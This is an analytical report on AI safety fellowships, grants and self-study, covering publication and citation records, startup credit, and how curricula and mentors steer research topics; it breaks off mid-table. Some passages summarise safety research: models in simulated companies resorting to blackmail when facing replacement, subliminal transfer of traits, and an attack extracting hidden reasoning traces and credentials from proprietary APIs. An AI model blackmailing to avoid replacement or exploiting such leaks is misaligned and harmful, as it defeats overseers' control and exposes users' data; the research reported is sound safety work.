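The table comes from MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, part of the same unsigned analysis as the study of MATS's coding test. Each fellow appears once, under the last stage they took part in, so someone who stayed on after the summer 2024 programme appears only under its extension. The last two columns give the median number of papers and the average number of citations per fellow.

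| Last stage at MATS | Fellows | With a paper | Share | Median papers | Mean citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023–24 | 26 | 14 | 54% | 1 | 41.7 |
| Its extension | 25 | 19 | 76% | 1 | 45.9 |
| Summer 2024 | 42 | 26 | 62% | 1 | 33.0 |
| Its extension | 33 | 31 | 94% | 3 | 37.8 |
| Winter 2024–25 | 27 | 19 | 70% | 2 | 10.3 |
| Its extension | 46 | 37 | 80% | 2 | 18.9 |
| Summer 2025 | 21 | 10 | 48% | 0 | 0.9 |
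| Its extension | 75 | 47 | 63% | 1 | 8.3 |
| Winter 2025–26 | 87 | 12 | 14% | 0 | 2.2 |

The winter 2025–26 fellows had only about six months to publish, while the summer 2024 fellows had about two years, so the share of winter fellows with a paper, 14%, will almost certainly rise. (Another table in the same analysis lists 13 of them as having a paper instead of 12.) Some research takes much longer than two years to appear. A team at the first AI Safety Camp began a paper in early 2018, and NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, accepted it in 2021.

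Fellows who stayed for an extension were more likely to publish than those who left. In the table's four rounds with an extension, 134 of the 179 who stayed (75%) had a paper, against 69 of the 116 who left (59%). Another 6 to 12 months of paid research must have helped. But MATS has relied on mentors' endorsements to decide who stays, so it probably also kept the people whose projects were already going well.

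Selection matters at the start of the programme too. MATS's models predicted fairly well from application data which fellows would publish, with AUCs between 0.72 and 0.78 in four cohorts. In the two latest cohorts, the strongest predictor was the score reviewers gave for an applicant's earlier publications. These AUCs are probably too high, because MATS built and tested each model on the same fellows, and one cohort had only 21 fellows. Still, people who had published before MATS were probably more likely to publish after it, and MATS can't take credit for all of their later papers.

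The tracker doesn't show where the papers appeared. In the alumni survey from the third quarter of 2025, about 64% of the 106 respondents in MATS's table had published something since the programme, and about 33% had a paper at a leading conference. The survey's answers about jobs look garbled, so these might be too. But for the summer 2024 and winter 2024–25 rounds, the survey's share with any publication is within four percentage points of the tracker's, which makes that less likely.

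### A small share of the papers gets most of the citations

Fellows who left after the winter 2023–24 round had a median of one paper and an average of nearly 42 citations. Most new papers don't collect that many citations in two years, so a few widely cited papers probably raised the average. MATS's overall totals confirm this, though the tracker analysis gives no distribution to check it against.

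MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* reports more than 220 papers by 631 participants, with over 19,000 citations and an h-index of 59. An h-index of 59 means that 59 papers have at least 59 citations each and none of the others has more than 59. If there are 220 papers, the other 161 have at most 161 × 59 = 9,499 citations between them, so the top 59 have at least 9,501, or half of the total.

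The top 59 papers must have much more than half of the citations, because the other 161 can't plausibly all have 59 each. If those 161 averaged 15, the top 59 would have 87% of the total. The average over all 220 papers is about 86 citations, and at least 73% of the papers fall below it, so a fellow who publishes a typical MATS paper can expect far fewer than that.

MATS's citations have also grown much faster than its papers. When MATS advertised its summer 2026 round, it reported more than 150 papers, 7,400 citations and an h-index of 37. Since then, its paper count has risen by about half and its citations have more than doubled. The citation total would have risen even if MATS fellows had stopped writing, because older papers keep collecting citations and there are many more new papers to cite them. The three largest machine learning conferences accepted 101 safety papers in 2023 and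 744 in 2025.

A programme's total can also include papers for which its fellows did only part of the work. MATS features a 2023 paper on sycophancy, the tendency of AI assistants to tell users what they want to hear. The paper has 19 authors, including one whom MATS credits as its fellow, Meg Tong. Tong may have done much of the work, but the paper's citations don't measure her share.

The dates in a programme's list of outputs can also be misleading. MATS lists contributions to a paper on debate between AI systems among the outputs of its summer 2024 cohort. The paper won a best paper award at the 2024 ICML conference, which had a submission deadline in early February, before the cohort started. The scholars may well have contributed, perhaps during an earlier round, but the summer programme can't have produced the paper.

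### Would the papers exist without MATS?

In the 2024 survey, MATS found that 68% of its 72 respondents had published alignment research during or since the programme. The most common type of publication was a post on LessWrong (45%), a discussion forum where much alignment research first appears. These posts don't have to pass peer review, so the 68% isn't comparable with a count of papers.

MATS also asked whether these publications would have happened without it. It reports that 78% of respondents said theirs "possibly" or "probably" would not have. Only 68% of the 72 respondents had published anything, so the 78% presumably refers to those 49 or so people, which would be about 38.

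MATS pooled the answers "possibly" and "probably", which mean very different things. Someone who thinks there is a one in five chance that the work would never have happened could truthfully answer "possibly". If most of the 38 chose "probably", MATS made a large difference by its alumni's own account, but if most chose "possibly", MATS may have caused only a few of the publications. MATS has the separate counts and could settle this by publishing them.

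The other answers suggest a smaller effect. 10% of alumni said MATS had brought their publication forward by more than six months, 14% said one to six months, and 8% said it had made the quality "much higher". Alumni could choose several answers, so these percentages can't be added to the 78%.

### Conference papers, workshop papers and preprints

Other programmes report their output in ways that are hard to compare, partly because "paper" can mean several things. Conferences such as NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR peer-review every main-track submission and reject most of them. Workshops at the same conferences take shorter, less finished work and are easier to get into. Anyone can post a preprint online with little or no review.

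LASR Labs gives the clearest breakdown of its publications. Its participants work in supervised teams of three or four, and each team is expected to submit a paper by the end of the 13-week programme. According to LASR Labs, four of its five teams in 2023 got papers into NeurIPS workshops or the ICLR conference, and all five summer 2024 papers got into NeurIPS workshops. It also reported three papers in the main NeurIPS 2025 conference, one of them chosen for a talk, and a best paper award at an ICML 2025 workshop. That is a strong record for such a small programme, although LASR Labs calls these results highlights and doesn't say how many papers were not accepted.

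SPAR's figures are hard to reconcile. SPAR tells applicants that most of its projects result in papers, and that ICML and NeurIPS have accepted some of them. In autumn 2025 Kairos, the nonprofit that runs SPAR, counted more than 50 publications from more than 800 people. That autumn's round had 309 participants on 80 projects, or about four per project. At that ratio, 800 people would have worked on roughly 200 projects, and if most had produced a published paper, there would be more than 100. Perhaps many of the papers stayed unpublished, or Kairos missed some.

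ERA doesn't publish a count of its alumni's papers, and says in *About the Fellowship* only that many have published at places such as NeurIPS. It also lists nine pieces of research by fellows from 2023 and 2024, without naming the venues. They include a benchmark for cooperation between language models and a study of how to verify international AI agreements.

Anthropic reports that over 65% of its fellows have published work from their fellowship. With more than 200 fellows, that is at least 130 people, but probably far fewer papers. Anthropic doesn't separate conference papers from preprints, blog posts and software. The rate is close to the 63% for MATS's summer 2025 extension, but Anthropic counts only work from the fellowship, while the MATS tracker covers what fellows published afterwards.

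AI Safety Camp logged 84 outputs across its first nine editions, of which 58 were blog posts, 15 were papers and 11 were software. The count of 15 papers includes one that is listed twice and two that were still drafts. The best-known paper is probably *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which a team from the fifth camp presented at ICML. It showed that a trained system can keep its skills in a new setting while pursuing the wrong goal.

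Arb Research looked for publications by the 101 people it traced from camps 4 to 6. It found that 67 had written about AI or AI safety, including forum posts, and that 48 had a publication in one of those fields. Only 21 of them had published for the first time after the camp, so the figure of 48 doesn't measure what the camp produced.

### What some of the papers found

Several of the best-known fellowship papers come from Anthropic's programme. In one project, fellows had a "teacher" model with a preference for owls generate sequences of numbers, then trained a "student" model on those numbers. The student developed the same preference, although nothing in the numbers referred to owls. The fellows called this subliminal learning. Misaligned behaviour could spread in the same way, even when the data was strictly filtered. This matters because developers often train one model on another's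 output. The effect occurred only when teacher and student shared the same base model.

Other Anthropic fellows placed 16 leading models in simulated companies, where the models could send emails and read sensitive information. When a model faced replacement, or its goals conflicted with the company's, it sometimes did serious harm. Models from several developers resorted to blackmail. The fellows designed the scenarios to put models under pressure, so the study shows what the models can do, but not how often they would do it in ordinary use.

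A third group worked on circuit tracing, which produces a diagram of some of the steps a model takes to reach an answer. Anthropic's interpretability team had already described the approach, and the fellows released open-source tools for it. Researchers elsewhere can now trace circuits in supported models, change the strength of an internal feature and see whether the output changes as they predicted. These tools may be more useful to the field than another paper would have been.

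*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, published in August 2026, has eight authors, including two MATS fellows, Alexander Panfilov and Joachim Schaeffer. Companies hide the step-by-step reasoning of their strongest models, but they send it to the user's computer as encrypted text, which the computer returns with the next request. The team found that a block of encrypted reasoning from one model also worked with other models from the same company. They gave the blocks to a weaker, less protected model, which wrote out the reasoning word for word.

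The attack worked on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The authors also decoded 315,320 blocks that developers had posted publicly without knowing what they contained, and recovered 182 passwords or other credentials and 367 pieces of personal information. They told the companies before publishing. The paper is too new to judge by its citations, but the companies had an obvious reason to act on it.

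It is hard to say how much of this work to credit to the fellows. At Anthropic, mentors propose the projects, and the company pays for about $15,000 of computing a month. That comes to $60,000 over four months, nearly as much as the stipend, and few people studying alone could afford it. Dan Valentine, a MATS alumnus now at Anthropic, described similar support from the mentor Ethan Perez, who advised on the direction of the research, got the team access to more models and computing, and introduced it to people who became collaborators.

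Mentors sometimes help more with getting a paper noticed than with its idea, and citation counts reflect that help only indirectly. The ERA fellow who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 paper on removing dangerous material from a model's training data, credited the fellowship with a "big counterfactual impact" on the paper and on how the team spread it. In a testimonial on ERA's alumni page, the fellow said that staff, speakers and other fellows advised showing the work to people at frontier companies.

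### Apollo Research, Timaeus and shared credit

Around 10% of MATS alumni, or about 45 of 446 people, have co-founded AI safety startups, according to MATS. The number of startups is probably smaller, since most have several founders. The best known is Apollo Research.

Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, took part in MATS in the winter of 2022–23 under the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger. In a testimonial published by MATS, he says Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened" without the programme. He explains that founders need to know and trust one another, and that MATS let them see how others worked before anyone had to commit. His explanation is believable and he was in a position to know, though testimonials tend to be generous.

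AI Safety Camp can also claim some credit for Apollo, where it counts six alumni, including both co-founders. Hobbhahn worked on a camp project before going to MATS, and the project team's paper was accepted at a NeurIPS workshop. Adding up the organisations founded by each programme's alumni would therefore count Apollo twice. ERA names an alumnus at Apollo and could list it as a success too.

MATS and AI Safety Camp could both be right to claim the whole of Apollo, just as each of the hypothetical Ruth's programmes could claim her career. The camp may have brought the founders into the field, and MATS may have brought them together. The simplest way to avoid counting Apollo twice is to list organisations by name, with every programme their founders attended, and never add the programmes' totals together. The evidence for MATS is stronger, because Apollo's founder has said what MATS contributed,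 while the camp's claim rests mostly on attendance.

Timaeus, which studies how a neural network's internal structure develops during training, is a more modest case. Its executive director, Jesse Hoogland, calls MATS "the inflection point" in becoming a safety researcher. But in MATS's 2024 survey, a founder of Timaeus described the programme's influence as "very hard to say". The founder thought something like the organisation's research agenda would probably have existed anyway, but that "we probably accelerated it by more than a year".

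It is unclear who "we" refers to, and the sentence is about the agenda rather than Timaeus. Even on the most generous reading, MATS gets credit for a head start of about a year, which is much less than it would get for an organisation that would never have existed without it. A list of startups founded by alumni counts Apollo and Timaeus equally.

Founders of two smaller organisations also estimated what difference MATS had made. For Cadenza Labs, they said that probably no version of it would have happened without MATS. For PRISM Eval, they said that MATS had sped things up by more than six months, and that possibly no version would have happened otherwise. One of PRISM Eval's co-founders has since started another company, WeaveMind. Counting new organisations would credit that person with two successes, but wouldn't show whether either organisation lasted or did anything useful.

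Programmes can share alumni who are employees of new organisations, as well as alumni who founded them. Einar Urdshals, whom ERA lists as an alumnus at Timaeus, also worked on a 2024 AI Safety Camp project about the structure of agents. Timaeus could therefore appear in the records of MATS, ERA and AI Safety Camp, for partly different reasons.

### What paper counts miss

Some research influences what companies do without attracting many citations, and it counts the same as any other paper in a tally of publications. For example, an Anthropic fellow developed a way to block whole classes of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) from only a handful of examples. Anthropic describes this method as a key part of the protections it uses for its more capable models.

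Other projects aren't meant to produce a paper. One team at AI Safety Camp 2025 handed out flyers in San Francisco several days a week for three months and talked to thousands of people about the dangers of AI. Another recorded a lecture series on one researcher's agenda. Whether these projects were good uses of time is debatable, but the lack of a paper isn't evidence that they weren't.

Paper counts also tend to miss experiments that fail or produce only preliminary results. One team at the same camp tested two explanations for the errors of a popular interpretability method. It got stuck training a tool for the first, and its results on the second were inconclusive. Its write-up could save others some time, but few conferences would publish it. A team of 23 people reported only preliminary results on how models handle numerical data.

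Kairos doesn't judge SPAR mainly by its papers. It recently identified around 80 people who had taken full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations after one of its programmes. Kairos had an AI agent look up what past participants were doing, then checked each case by hand. A university group organiser praised Kairos for caring about more than "getting more people to output mech interp [mechanistic interpretability] papers". A programme that takes beginners for a few hours a week may well do more good by finding promising people than by publishing their first projects.

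Counting publications also means counting every paper as progress. Arb Research declined to rate the quality of the camp's research, partly because it is often unclear how much a piece of work helps safety and how much it helps make AI more powerful. Citation counts have the same problem, because researchers who want more capable models can also cite safety papers.

Rewarding programmes for papers could even make the research worse, because a team that must submit something within three months has good reason to pick a question it can answer in that time. LASR Labs seems aware of the problem. Its participants spend the first week criticising possible projects before they choose one, and it warns that two equally well-executed projects "can differ enormously in how much they matter".

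## Independent study: grants and first-person accounts

No programme tracks the papers or jobs of people who teach themselves, so information about them comes from study guides, grant lists and their own accounts.

### What the guides recommend

The most detailed recent guide to independent study is Neel Nanda's *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher* (2025), which divides the path into three stages measured in weeks. Nanda, who works at Google DeepMind and mentors MATS fellows, thinks mechanistic interpretability is unusually easy to learn alone because there is plenty of teaching material and experiments are cheap and quick.

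The first stage lasts a month at most and assumes basic Python and some machine learning. Learners write a small language model from scratch, for which Nanda recommends ARENA's exercises, and then learn to program a few standard techniques. In one exercise, they have an AI model write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, and run them through a small model. They average the small model's internal activity for each set and subtract the sad average from the happy one. If they add the difference to the small model's activity while it writes, its text should become happier, which they can check by having another model score it.

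The second stage is two to four weeks of throwaway projects, each lasting one to five days. The projects needn't be original, and a small extension of a published paper is fine. Learners spend at least an hour after each one working out what went wrong. In the third stage, they work in sprints of one or two weeks and drop the project after each sprint unless it looks truly promising. They also start to publish write-ups, which Nanda considers the best credential for getting a job, a PhD place or a mentor's attention.

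On this schedule, someone could begin serious research within two months. ARENA's participants thought it would take them a little longer to cover its curriculum alone, but that curriculum also includes reinforcement learning and evaluations.

Nanda warns most strongly against spending months reading papers before writing any code. One reader recognised this habit in themselves, having followed links until they found an article that recommended doing something else, and thought they would have learned much more by just trying something. In an earlier list of prerequisites, Nanda and Smith argued that people "wildly overestimate the actual core skills required".

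Nanda doesn't recommend working alone for long, though. He describes self-study largely as preparation for getting a mentor, and he tells learners in the guide to make finding one a major priority. He was surprised by how much difference a weekly meeting made to the people he supervised. Newcomers to interpretability in his MATS stream often publish a paper at a top conference within a few months.

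### Grants from the Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund paid for much independent study. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists the 327 grants, worth about $12 million, that the fund made from January 2022 to April 2023. Many went to individuals who wanted time to learn. The table gives six examples.

| What the grant was for | Months | Amount | Per month |
|---|---|---|---|
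| Moving from mathematics to AI safety, including replicating a paper | 3 | $5,300 | $1,770 |
| Machine learning engineering skills | 3.5 | $8,720 | $2,490 |
| AI safety study and research projects | 6 | $26,150 | $4,360 |
| Study of technical alignment research | 12 | $96,000 | $8,000 |
| Self-study and collaboration with researchers | 6 | $50,000 | $8,330 |
| A published curriculum and a project | 6 | $65,000 | $10,830 |

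The monthly amounts differ so much partly because the fund often aimed to pay about 70% of what someone could earn in industry, so a grant's size may reflect the recipient's potential salary more than the cost of studying.

The fund approved 37% of applications, a far higher share than fellowships accept. But that rate covers every kind of project, and the fund became stricter at the end of 2022, when it had less money. Its managers didn't necessarily think independent work was the best option. One recommended $50,000 for Joseph Bloom, a top participant in an ARENA bootcamp, to do six months of interpretability research, but also urged him to apply for jobs because people are generally more productive in an organisation. The manager saw the grant as a good use of money if nobody hired him.

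### How many grantees became researchers?

The best-known figure for the cost of self-study is $53,000 a year, which Arb Research compared with the cost of AI Safety Camp. Arb averaged the fund's grants that mentioned "upskilling" but didn't trace any of the grantees. It assumed that every grant produced a researcher who would not otherwise have entered the field. The camp still looked cheaper, even though this assumption favored self-study.

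The comparison is a little unfair to the grants, because many lasted less than a year. A six-month grant at Arb's average rate would cost $26,500. To match the top of Arb's range for the camp, $30,000 per new researcher, about 88% of six-month grantees would have to become researchers who wouldn't have done so without the grant. The true share is almost certainly lower, since some would have become researchers anyway and others presumably gave up. Arb also pointed out that the camp takes people at an earlier stage, so a grantee may be more likely than a camp participant to become a researcher, with or without the money.

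*2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021) is an outside check, based on online searches, of what came of 23 earlier grants worth about $804,000. Eleven had gone at least as well as expected, six had gone worse, and Sempere found very little information about the other six. The share that met expectations was therefore between 48% and 74%, depending on how those six went. Sempere describes the success rate as 30% to 40%, which is closer to the share of the money that went to successful grants (41%).

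These results provide little evidence about self-study. The 23 grants included one for a YouTube channel and another for a community centre in Moscow, and the fund seems to have made its first study grants only in early 2019. Sempere's most relevant finding is that people who had already done the kind of work they applied for did significantly better, which favours applicants who can afford to do that work unpaid first.

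A reader of the fund's 2023 report asked what share of its study grantees were doing useful work several years later. Someone from the fund replied that it had no public data, but that informal checks suggested the grants often helped people progress faster. The fund was planning proper evaluations involving outsiders and hoped to share data within months, but it doesn't seem to have published any.

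EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains that the fund is now closing because other funders offer career transition grants and its managers prefer to do other work. Individuals will be able to apply to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, at any time. The announcement gives no outcomes for past grants. Somebody could still look up the named grantees, as BlueDot did with its 2022 participants, but they would miss many people, because in the 2022–23 period alone, 52 recipients asked the fund not to report on their grants publicly.

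### BlueDot's rapid grants

BlueDot Impact makes much smaller grants. By 14 April 2026, it had given out 77 "rapid grants" totalling just over $50,000, mostly to people who had taken or taught its courses. Most of the grants paid for computing and access to AI models, so that people could test models, train small ones or replicate safety research.

BlueDot describes six of the larger grants, totaling $26,000. If the total was only slightly above $50,000, the other 71 grants averaged about $340. Together they cost less than four months of one MATS fellow's stipend, so they wouldn't need to achieve much to be worthwhile.

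BlueDot hasn't said how many of the grants led to a finished project, a paper or a job. It calls the larger grants some of its "highest-impact bets", but few of them paid for alignment research. One paid for AI safety meetups in Poland, which have drawn hundreds of people and sent dozens to BlueDot's courses. Another paid for a trip to a biosecurity conference. A third gave someone $8,000 to leave a start-up programme and test an idea for an AI safety company. BlueDot wants to triple the total and has raised the maximum grant to $10,000.

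BlueDot found many of its grantees through its project sprint, in which people spend five weeks on a piece of research. Two projects from January 2026 are examples of what one person can do in that time. Ivan Wiryadi took a published method that reads a model's internal activity to spot high-stakes conversations, and tested it on text translated into Indonesian. It worked almost as well as before, with the AUC falling from 0.905 to 0.896 on one model and from 0.897 to 0.887 on another.

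Tristan von Busch reproduced earlier work on models that reason internally instead of in written words, and extended it to a different model. Von Busch found that the model's intermediate states sometimes showed its answer changing from wrong to right. The results are modest but useful, and both projects build on published work, as Nanda advises beginners to do. BlueDot chose them as among the best, so they aren't typical, and it doesn't say whether either received a grant.

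### People who tried it

Jay Bailey had been a software engineer for three or four years and had almost no machine learning experience when the Long-Term Future Fund awarded him $79,120 in June 2022. His *Reflections on my 5-month alignment upskilling grant* describes studying reinforcement learning, the design of language models and the mathematics of machine learning. MATS then invited him to Berkeley for two months of research under Owain Evans.

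Five months of study had prepared Bailey well enough to get into a fellowship, but he still didn't know whether he would like the research, and the next stage was harder. In *Reflections on my first year of AI safety research*, he says that most of the story is "me flailing around unsure of what to do". He eventually found work in the field that suited him, but mechanistic interpretability had not. He told a reader that the daily work felt like drudgery, and that after the first obvious experiments, of the kind Nanda's demonstrations teach, it was hard to know what to try next.

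Another programmer began 2022 expecting to return to software engineering after a programming retreat, but spent almost the whole year becoming more committed to alignment research. They wrote *My first year in AI alignment* because they thought many people were trying independent research without much structure or information, and they warned that experiences vary enormously.

*I'm leaving AI alignment* describes one person's four-year attempt to become an alignment researcher, which they then gave up. They name funding as the main requirement for working independently. They also say that people treated them well and that nobody except themselves should have done anything differently.

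*Why I'm not yet a full-time technical alignment researcher* describes getting stuck at an earlier point. Funders and employers want evidence of ability before they pay anyone, and people usually provide it by publishing ideas online. But the writer feared that publishing might do harm, because many ideas about alignment could also help people build more powerful AI. Someone with that worry can't easily follow Nanda's advice to publish, and will look weaker to a funder than an equally able person without it.

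Independent research looks much more attractive once funders trust a person's work. In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, an established researcher reports earning about $90,000 a year while choosing what to work on. Each grant application took about a day to write, and funders usually replied within a month.

These accounts can't show how often people succeed. Someone who gives up early has little to write about and probably no readers, while Bailey published his first account within days of his invitation from MATS. Evaluators can also be reluctant to publish failures. Sempere kept most of the individual grant assessments private, partly because a bad review could hurt someone who had taken a reasonable risk. The two Sempere published were of grants that had gone at least as well as expected.

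### Few people study entirely alone

Self-study is also hard to separate from programmes in these accounts. Bailey received a grant before joining MATS, and Bloom received one after ARENA. The fund gave Dan Valentine $25,000 in September 2022 for a year's move into alignment research. He is presumably the MATS alumnus of that name who now works at Anthropic. The fund also paid several people to continue projects they had started at MATS.

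Programmes and funders can therefore claim credit for the same people. Arb thought Lucius Bushnaq of Apollo Research had achieved the most among the survey respondents who said AI Safety Camp had been pivotal. Bushnaq also shared two grants from the fund, of $125,000 and $72,560, for research on how neural networks divide into parts. Arb compared the camp and the grants as alternatives, even though Bushnaq benefited from both.

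A software engineer who had already read about AI safety wrote in *Completing the BlueDot Technical AI Safety Course* that the short course's weekly discussions helped them retain the material and kept them going through a busy period, which self-paced study rarely did. One unit led them to start their own interpretability project. A former AI Safety Camp participant, commenting on Arb Research's *Impact assessment of AI Safety Camp*, said the main benefit was encouragement to attempt the work at all, which they guessed about a quarter of their cohort needed.

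Many fellows would have worked alone if they hadn't got in. When MATS asked its summer 2023 scholars what they would otherwise have done, the most likely answers included independent study, independent research and a job at a technology company. Only 13 expected they would have done research under a mentor. Of the 17 scholars who compared MATS with their alternative in an optional survey, nine said they would have spent the time somewhat less usefully and eight said much less usefully. These answers are unsurprising, since all 17 had chosen MATS over the alternative.

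MATS also asked scholars how large a grant would have been worth as much to them as their one-to-one meetings with support staff. The median answer was $750. The average was $3,705, raised by one scholar who answered $40,000 and confirmed that it wasn't a typo. That scholar had received help with choosing a project, setting priorities and getting through difficult periods. Most people studying alone could probably manage without this support, but a few might lose a great deal.

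### What AI tools have changed

Independent learners can now ask a language model for help when they get stuck. Nanda thinks a model's answers are often better informed than a beginner's, though rarely better than an expert's, and that anyone who doesn't use models regularly is missing out. He suggests giving a model a survey of the field, explaining a technique to it and asking what the explanation gets wrong. He also suggests presenting the explanation as somebody else's, because models' responses tend to flatter the user.

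There is little evidence of how much language models help. In September 2025, Nanda wrote that his MATS scholars from six months earlier had been strikingly better than those from a year earlier, and attributed a good part of the difference to better models. This is one mentor's impression, and he may also have had stronger applicants. His scholars could also consult him, so people working alone may have benefited less, or they may have benefited more because they had nobody else to ask. One reader of the guide learned well with Google's Gemini but more slowly with Claude Opus, and found GPT-5's explanations too terse. Those models are now out of date, and Nanda expected his advice on them to go out of date too.

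Coding help should matter most in the middle of the path, where learners replicate papers and run small experiments. Finishing a replication showed skill and persistence when it took weeks of programming. If a coding agent can do most of that work, funders and mentors will learn less from the result and may look more closely at how the applicant chose the question and checked the answer. Bailey's trouble was deciding what to try next, and faster coding would not necessarily have helped with that.

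## How curricula and mentors shape the choice of research agenda

People who study alone can change direction whenever they like, but course organisers decide in advance which topics get a session, and fellowship organisers decide which mentors to accept. These decisions could influence what much of the field works on. In early 2024, Rocket and colleagues estimated that the field had about 500 technical researchers, while MATS alone was training about 60 newcomers at a time.

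### What the courses and bootcamps teach

Richard Ngo, then a PhD student at Cambridge, designed the curriculum of BlueDot's alignment course. The 2022 version started with arguments that powerful AI might pursue the wrong goals. It then covered ways to supervise such systems, interpretability, governance and agent foundations (the theory of idealised agents). BlueDot later removed agent foundations.

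By June 2024 the course had about eight weekly learning sessions, including one on mechanistic interpretability. Jones reports that this session's readings got the highest ratings. The session also drew the most complaints, because several participants found the readings very hard, and some suggested spreading them over two weeks. People who could follow the material probably enjoyed it, while others may have concluded that they weren't suited to technical research.

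The June 2024 round also added a session on robustness (making models behave well when the input is unusual or hostile), unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge from a model) and AI control. Participants found control the least relevant of the three. BlueDot considered dropping it, partly because there were few good readings on the topic.

By 2026 BlueDot Impact advertised control as one of its main topics, along with alignment (including training on human feedback), mechanistic interpretability, evaluations and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), and scalable oversight (how to supervise AI on work that people can't easily check). The 2026 course takes 30 hours, so each agenda gets a few hours at most. A course may leave out an agenda simply because nobody has written a good introduction to it yet.

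ARENA goes much deeper into fewer topics. The table compares the taught days, excluding the projects at the end, in its second bootcamp (described by O'Rourke and McDougall) and its eighth (from ARENA's timetable).

| Chapter | Summer 2023 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Basics of neural networks | 5 days (21%) | 5 days, optional (25%) |
| Transformers and interpretability | 8 days (33%) | 5 days (25%) |
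| Reinforcement learning | 7 days (29%) | 5 days (25%) |
| Training large models | 4 days (17%) | – |
| Evaluations, with some AI control | – | 5 days (25%) |

Excluding the introductory week, interpretability's share fell from 42% to 33%. Both figures slightly overstate that share, because the interpretability chapter includes building a transformer (the kind of network behind today's language models), which is useful in almost any technical safety work. ARENA added a chapter on alignment science in 2026, but its timetable doesn't show how many days this took.

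The organisers already thought in 2023 that interpretability took up too much of the course. O'Rourke and McDougall said it was included because experiments give quick feedback, beginners can start without much background or computing power, and there are plenty of open problems. They planned to add more on other agendas, such as scalable oversight and adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs designed to make it fail.

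Three years later, scalable oversight was still among the topics that participants most often asked ARENA to add, along with red-teaming, coding with AI agents and more material on control. One participant asked whether the course should cut back on mechanistic interpretability because the industry's priorities were changing. But nine of the 26 named the interpretability week as their favourite part, more than any other part of the course.

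The company fellowships publish lists of research areas instead of a syllabus. Anthropic lists scalable oversight, adversarial robustness and AI control, mechanistic interpretability, AI security, model welfare, and "model organisms", models trained to misbehave so that researchers can study the problem. OpenAI's priorities for its first fellows include safety evaluation, ethics, robustness, privacy, oversight of AI agents, and misuse that could do severe harm.

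OpenAI's list of research areas, which it says is incomplete, doesn't include interpretability. ARENA has no chapter on ethics or privacy. The two companies' lists show what a newcomer could work on, but neither company reports how many fellows work in each area.

### What newcomers have worked on

At the end of the winter 2023–24 MATS round, scholars presented their research over two days, the first of which was entirely on interpretability. According to Rocket and colleagues, interpretability featured in 52% of the talks, and mechanistic interpretability in 37%. Ryan Kidd of MATS later gave a breakdown by scholar, with 44% in interpretability.

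The table compares Kidd's figures with those for two later rounds. For winter 2024–25, MATS classified scholars by their mentor's research track. The summer 2025 figures are the number of people named on the posters that MATS (2025) lists under each track, as a share of all 98 fellows. Security and smaller categories make up the rest.

| Research area | Winter 2023–24 | Winter 2024–25 | Summer 2025 |
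|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 44% | 23% | 16% |
| Oversight and control | 17% | 31% | 31% |
| Evaluations | 18% | 22% | 17% |
| Agent foundations and related theory | 8% | 13% | 9% |
| Governance | – | 10% | 8% |

The number of people working on interpretability fell from about 28 to 18 and then 16, and their share also fell, although the programme grew by more than half. By summer 2025 there were 11 posters on interpretability and 21 on oversight and control.

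Some of this change may come from how MATS labelled the projects. MATS lists under "evaluations" a project that located a language model's concept of itself in its internal activity and altered that concept, which many people would call interpretability. A project listed under "interpretability" used language models to find flaws in reward models (which score another model's answers during training), apparently without looking inside them. The labels probably reflect the mentor's usual field as much as the methods a fellow used. But relabelling a few projects would not bring interpretability's share back to 44%.

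The available figures for summer 2026 are for streams, not fellows. MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* divides 34 empirical streams into 13 on control and oversight, 11 on dangerous capabilities, eight on interpretability and a few others, with one stream counted in two groups. It leaves out the stream run by Neel Nanda, who selects interpretability fellows separately. Streams also differ in size, so interpretability's share of fellows could be well above or below its 24% share of these streams.

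MATS has since broadened. Its *autumn 2026* lists seven tracks, including biosecurity and a track for people who want to found organisations, both new that autumn.

Even when interpretability dominated MATS, other programmes had a very different mix of projects. In early 2024, AI Safety Camp had 130 participants on 26 projects, ranging from agent foundations and mechanistic interpretability to copyright litigation. Anyone could propose a project. Linda Linsefors, one of the two organisers, accepted a proposal if it had a reasonable plan, a consistent argument for how it could reduce the risk from AI, and no large danger of harm. She thinks the solution to alignment may be something nobody has thought of, and that the way to find it is to let people follow their own ideas and "avoid top down curation".

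The camp's organisers still influence the mix of projects. Remmelt Ellen, the other organiser, believes nobody can make artificial general intelligence safe, and accepts only projects that aim to stop AI progress. Most of the projects were in Linsefors's separate stream. Because the two disagree, the camp covers more approaches than either would probably have chosen alone.

A commenter on Rocket and colleagues' report said ERA was planning for two-thirds of its fellows to work on governance, including technical governance. People apply to the programme that suits them, so part of the difference between ERA and MATS must come from who applied. But since one programme planned for two-thirds governance and another had 44% interpretability, neither figure can be a good guide to what newcomers in general want to study.

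### How MATS chooses its mentors

MATS's executives chose the mentors for winter 2023–24. They considered how much an agenda might reduce catastrophic risk, what experts they trusted thought of it, whether it could lead to a new approach if the existing ones failed, and what the mentor would do without MATS. Rocket and colleagues explain that they wanted a "diverse portfolio of research bets" and worried that too many mentors with a similar style could unintentionally shift the whole field.

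Funders also had some influence, because the number of scholars MATS could afford depended partly on how much funders liked the mentors. After the round, MATS decided that it had too much mechanistic interpretability. It planned to move towards evaluations, scalable oversight and control, and to set up a board of advisers.

A year later, 87 people applied to be mentors and asked for a total of 223 scholars, while MATS expected to take 80. MATS listed about 100 possible advisers and invited about 30, of whom 12 accepted. They came from nonprofits, AI companies' safety teams, policy institutes and funders.

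The advisers mostly assessed applicants in their own field. They rated each applicant from 1 to 10, suggested how many scholars the applicant should mentor, and declared any conflict of interest. The typical applicant got four ratings. MATS generally accepted people who averaged 7 or higher, plus some of those between 5 and 7 to keep the research varied. It also accepted one very prominent researcher who had applied late.

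MATS calls its selection process a "chain of trust". It chooses advisers, whose ratings largely determine who becomes a mentor. The mentors choose scholars, who often choose their own projects.

| Track | Applied to mentor | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
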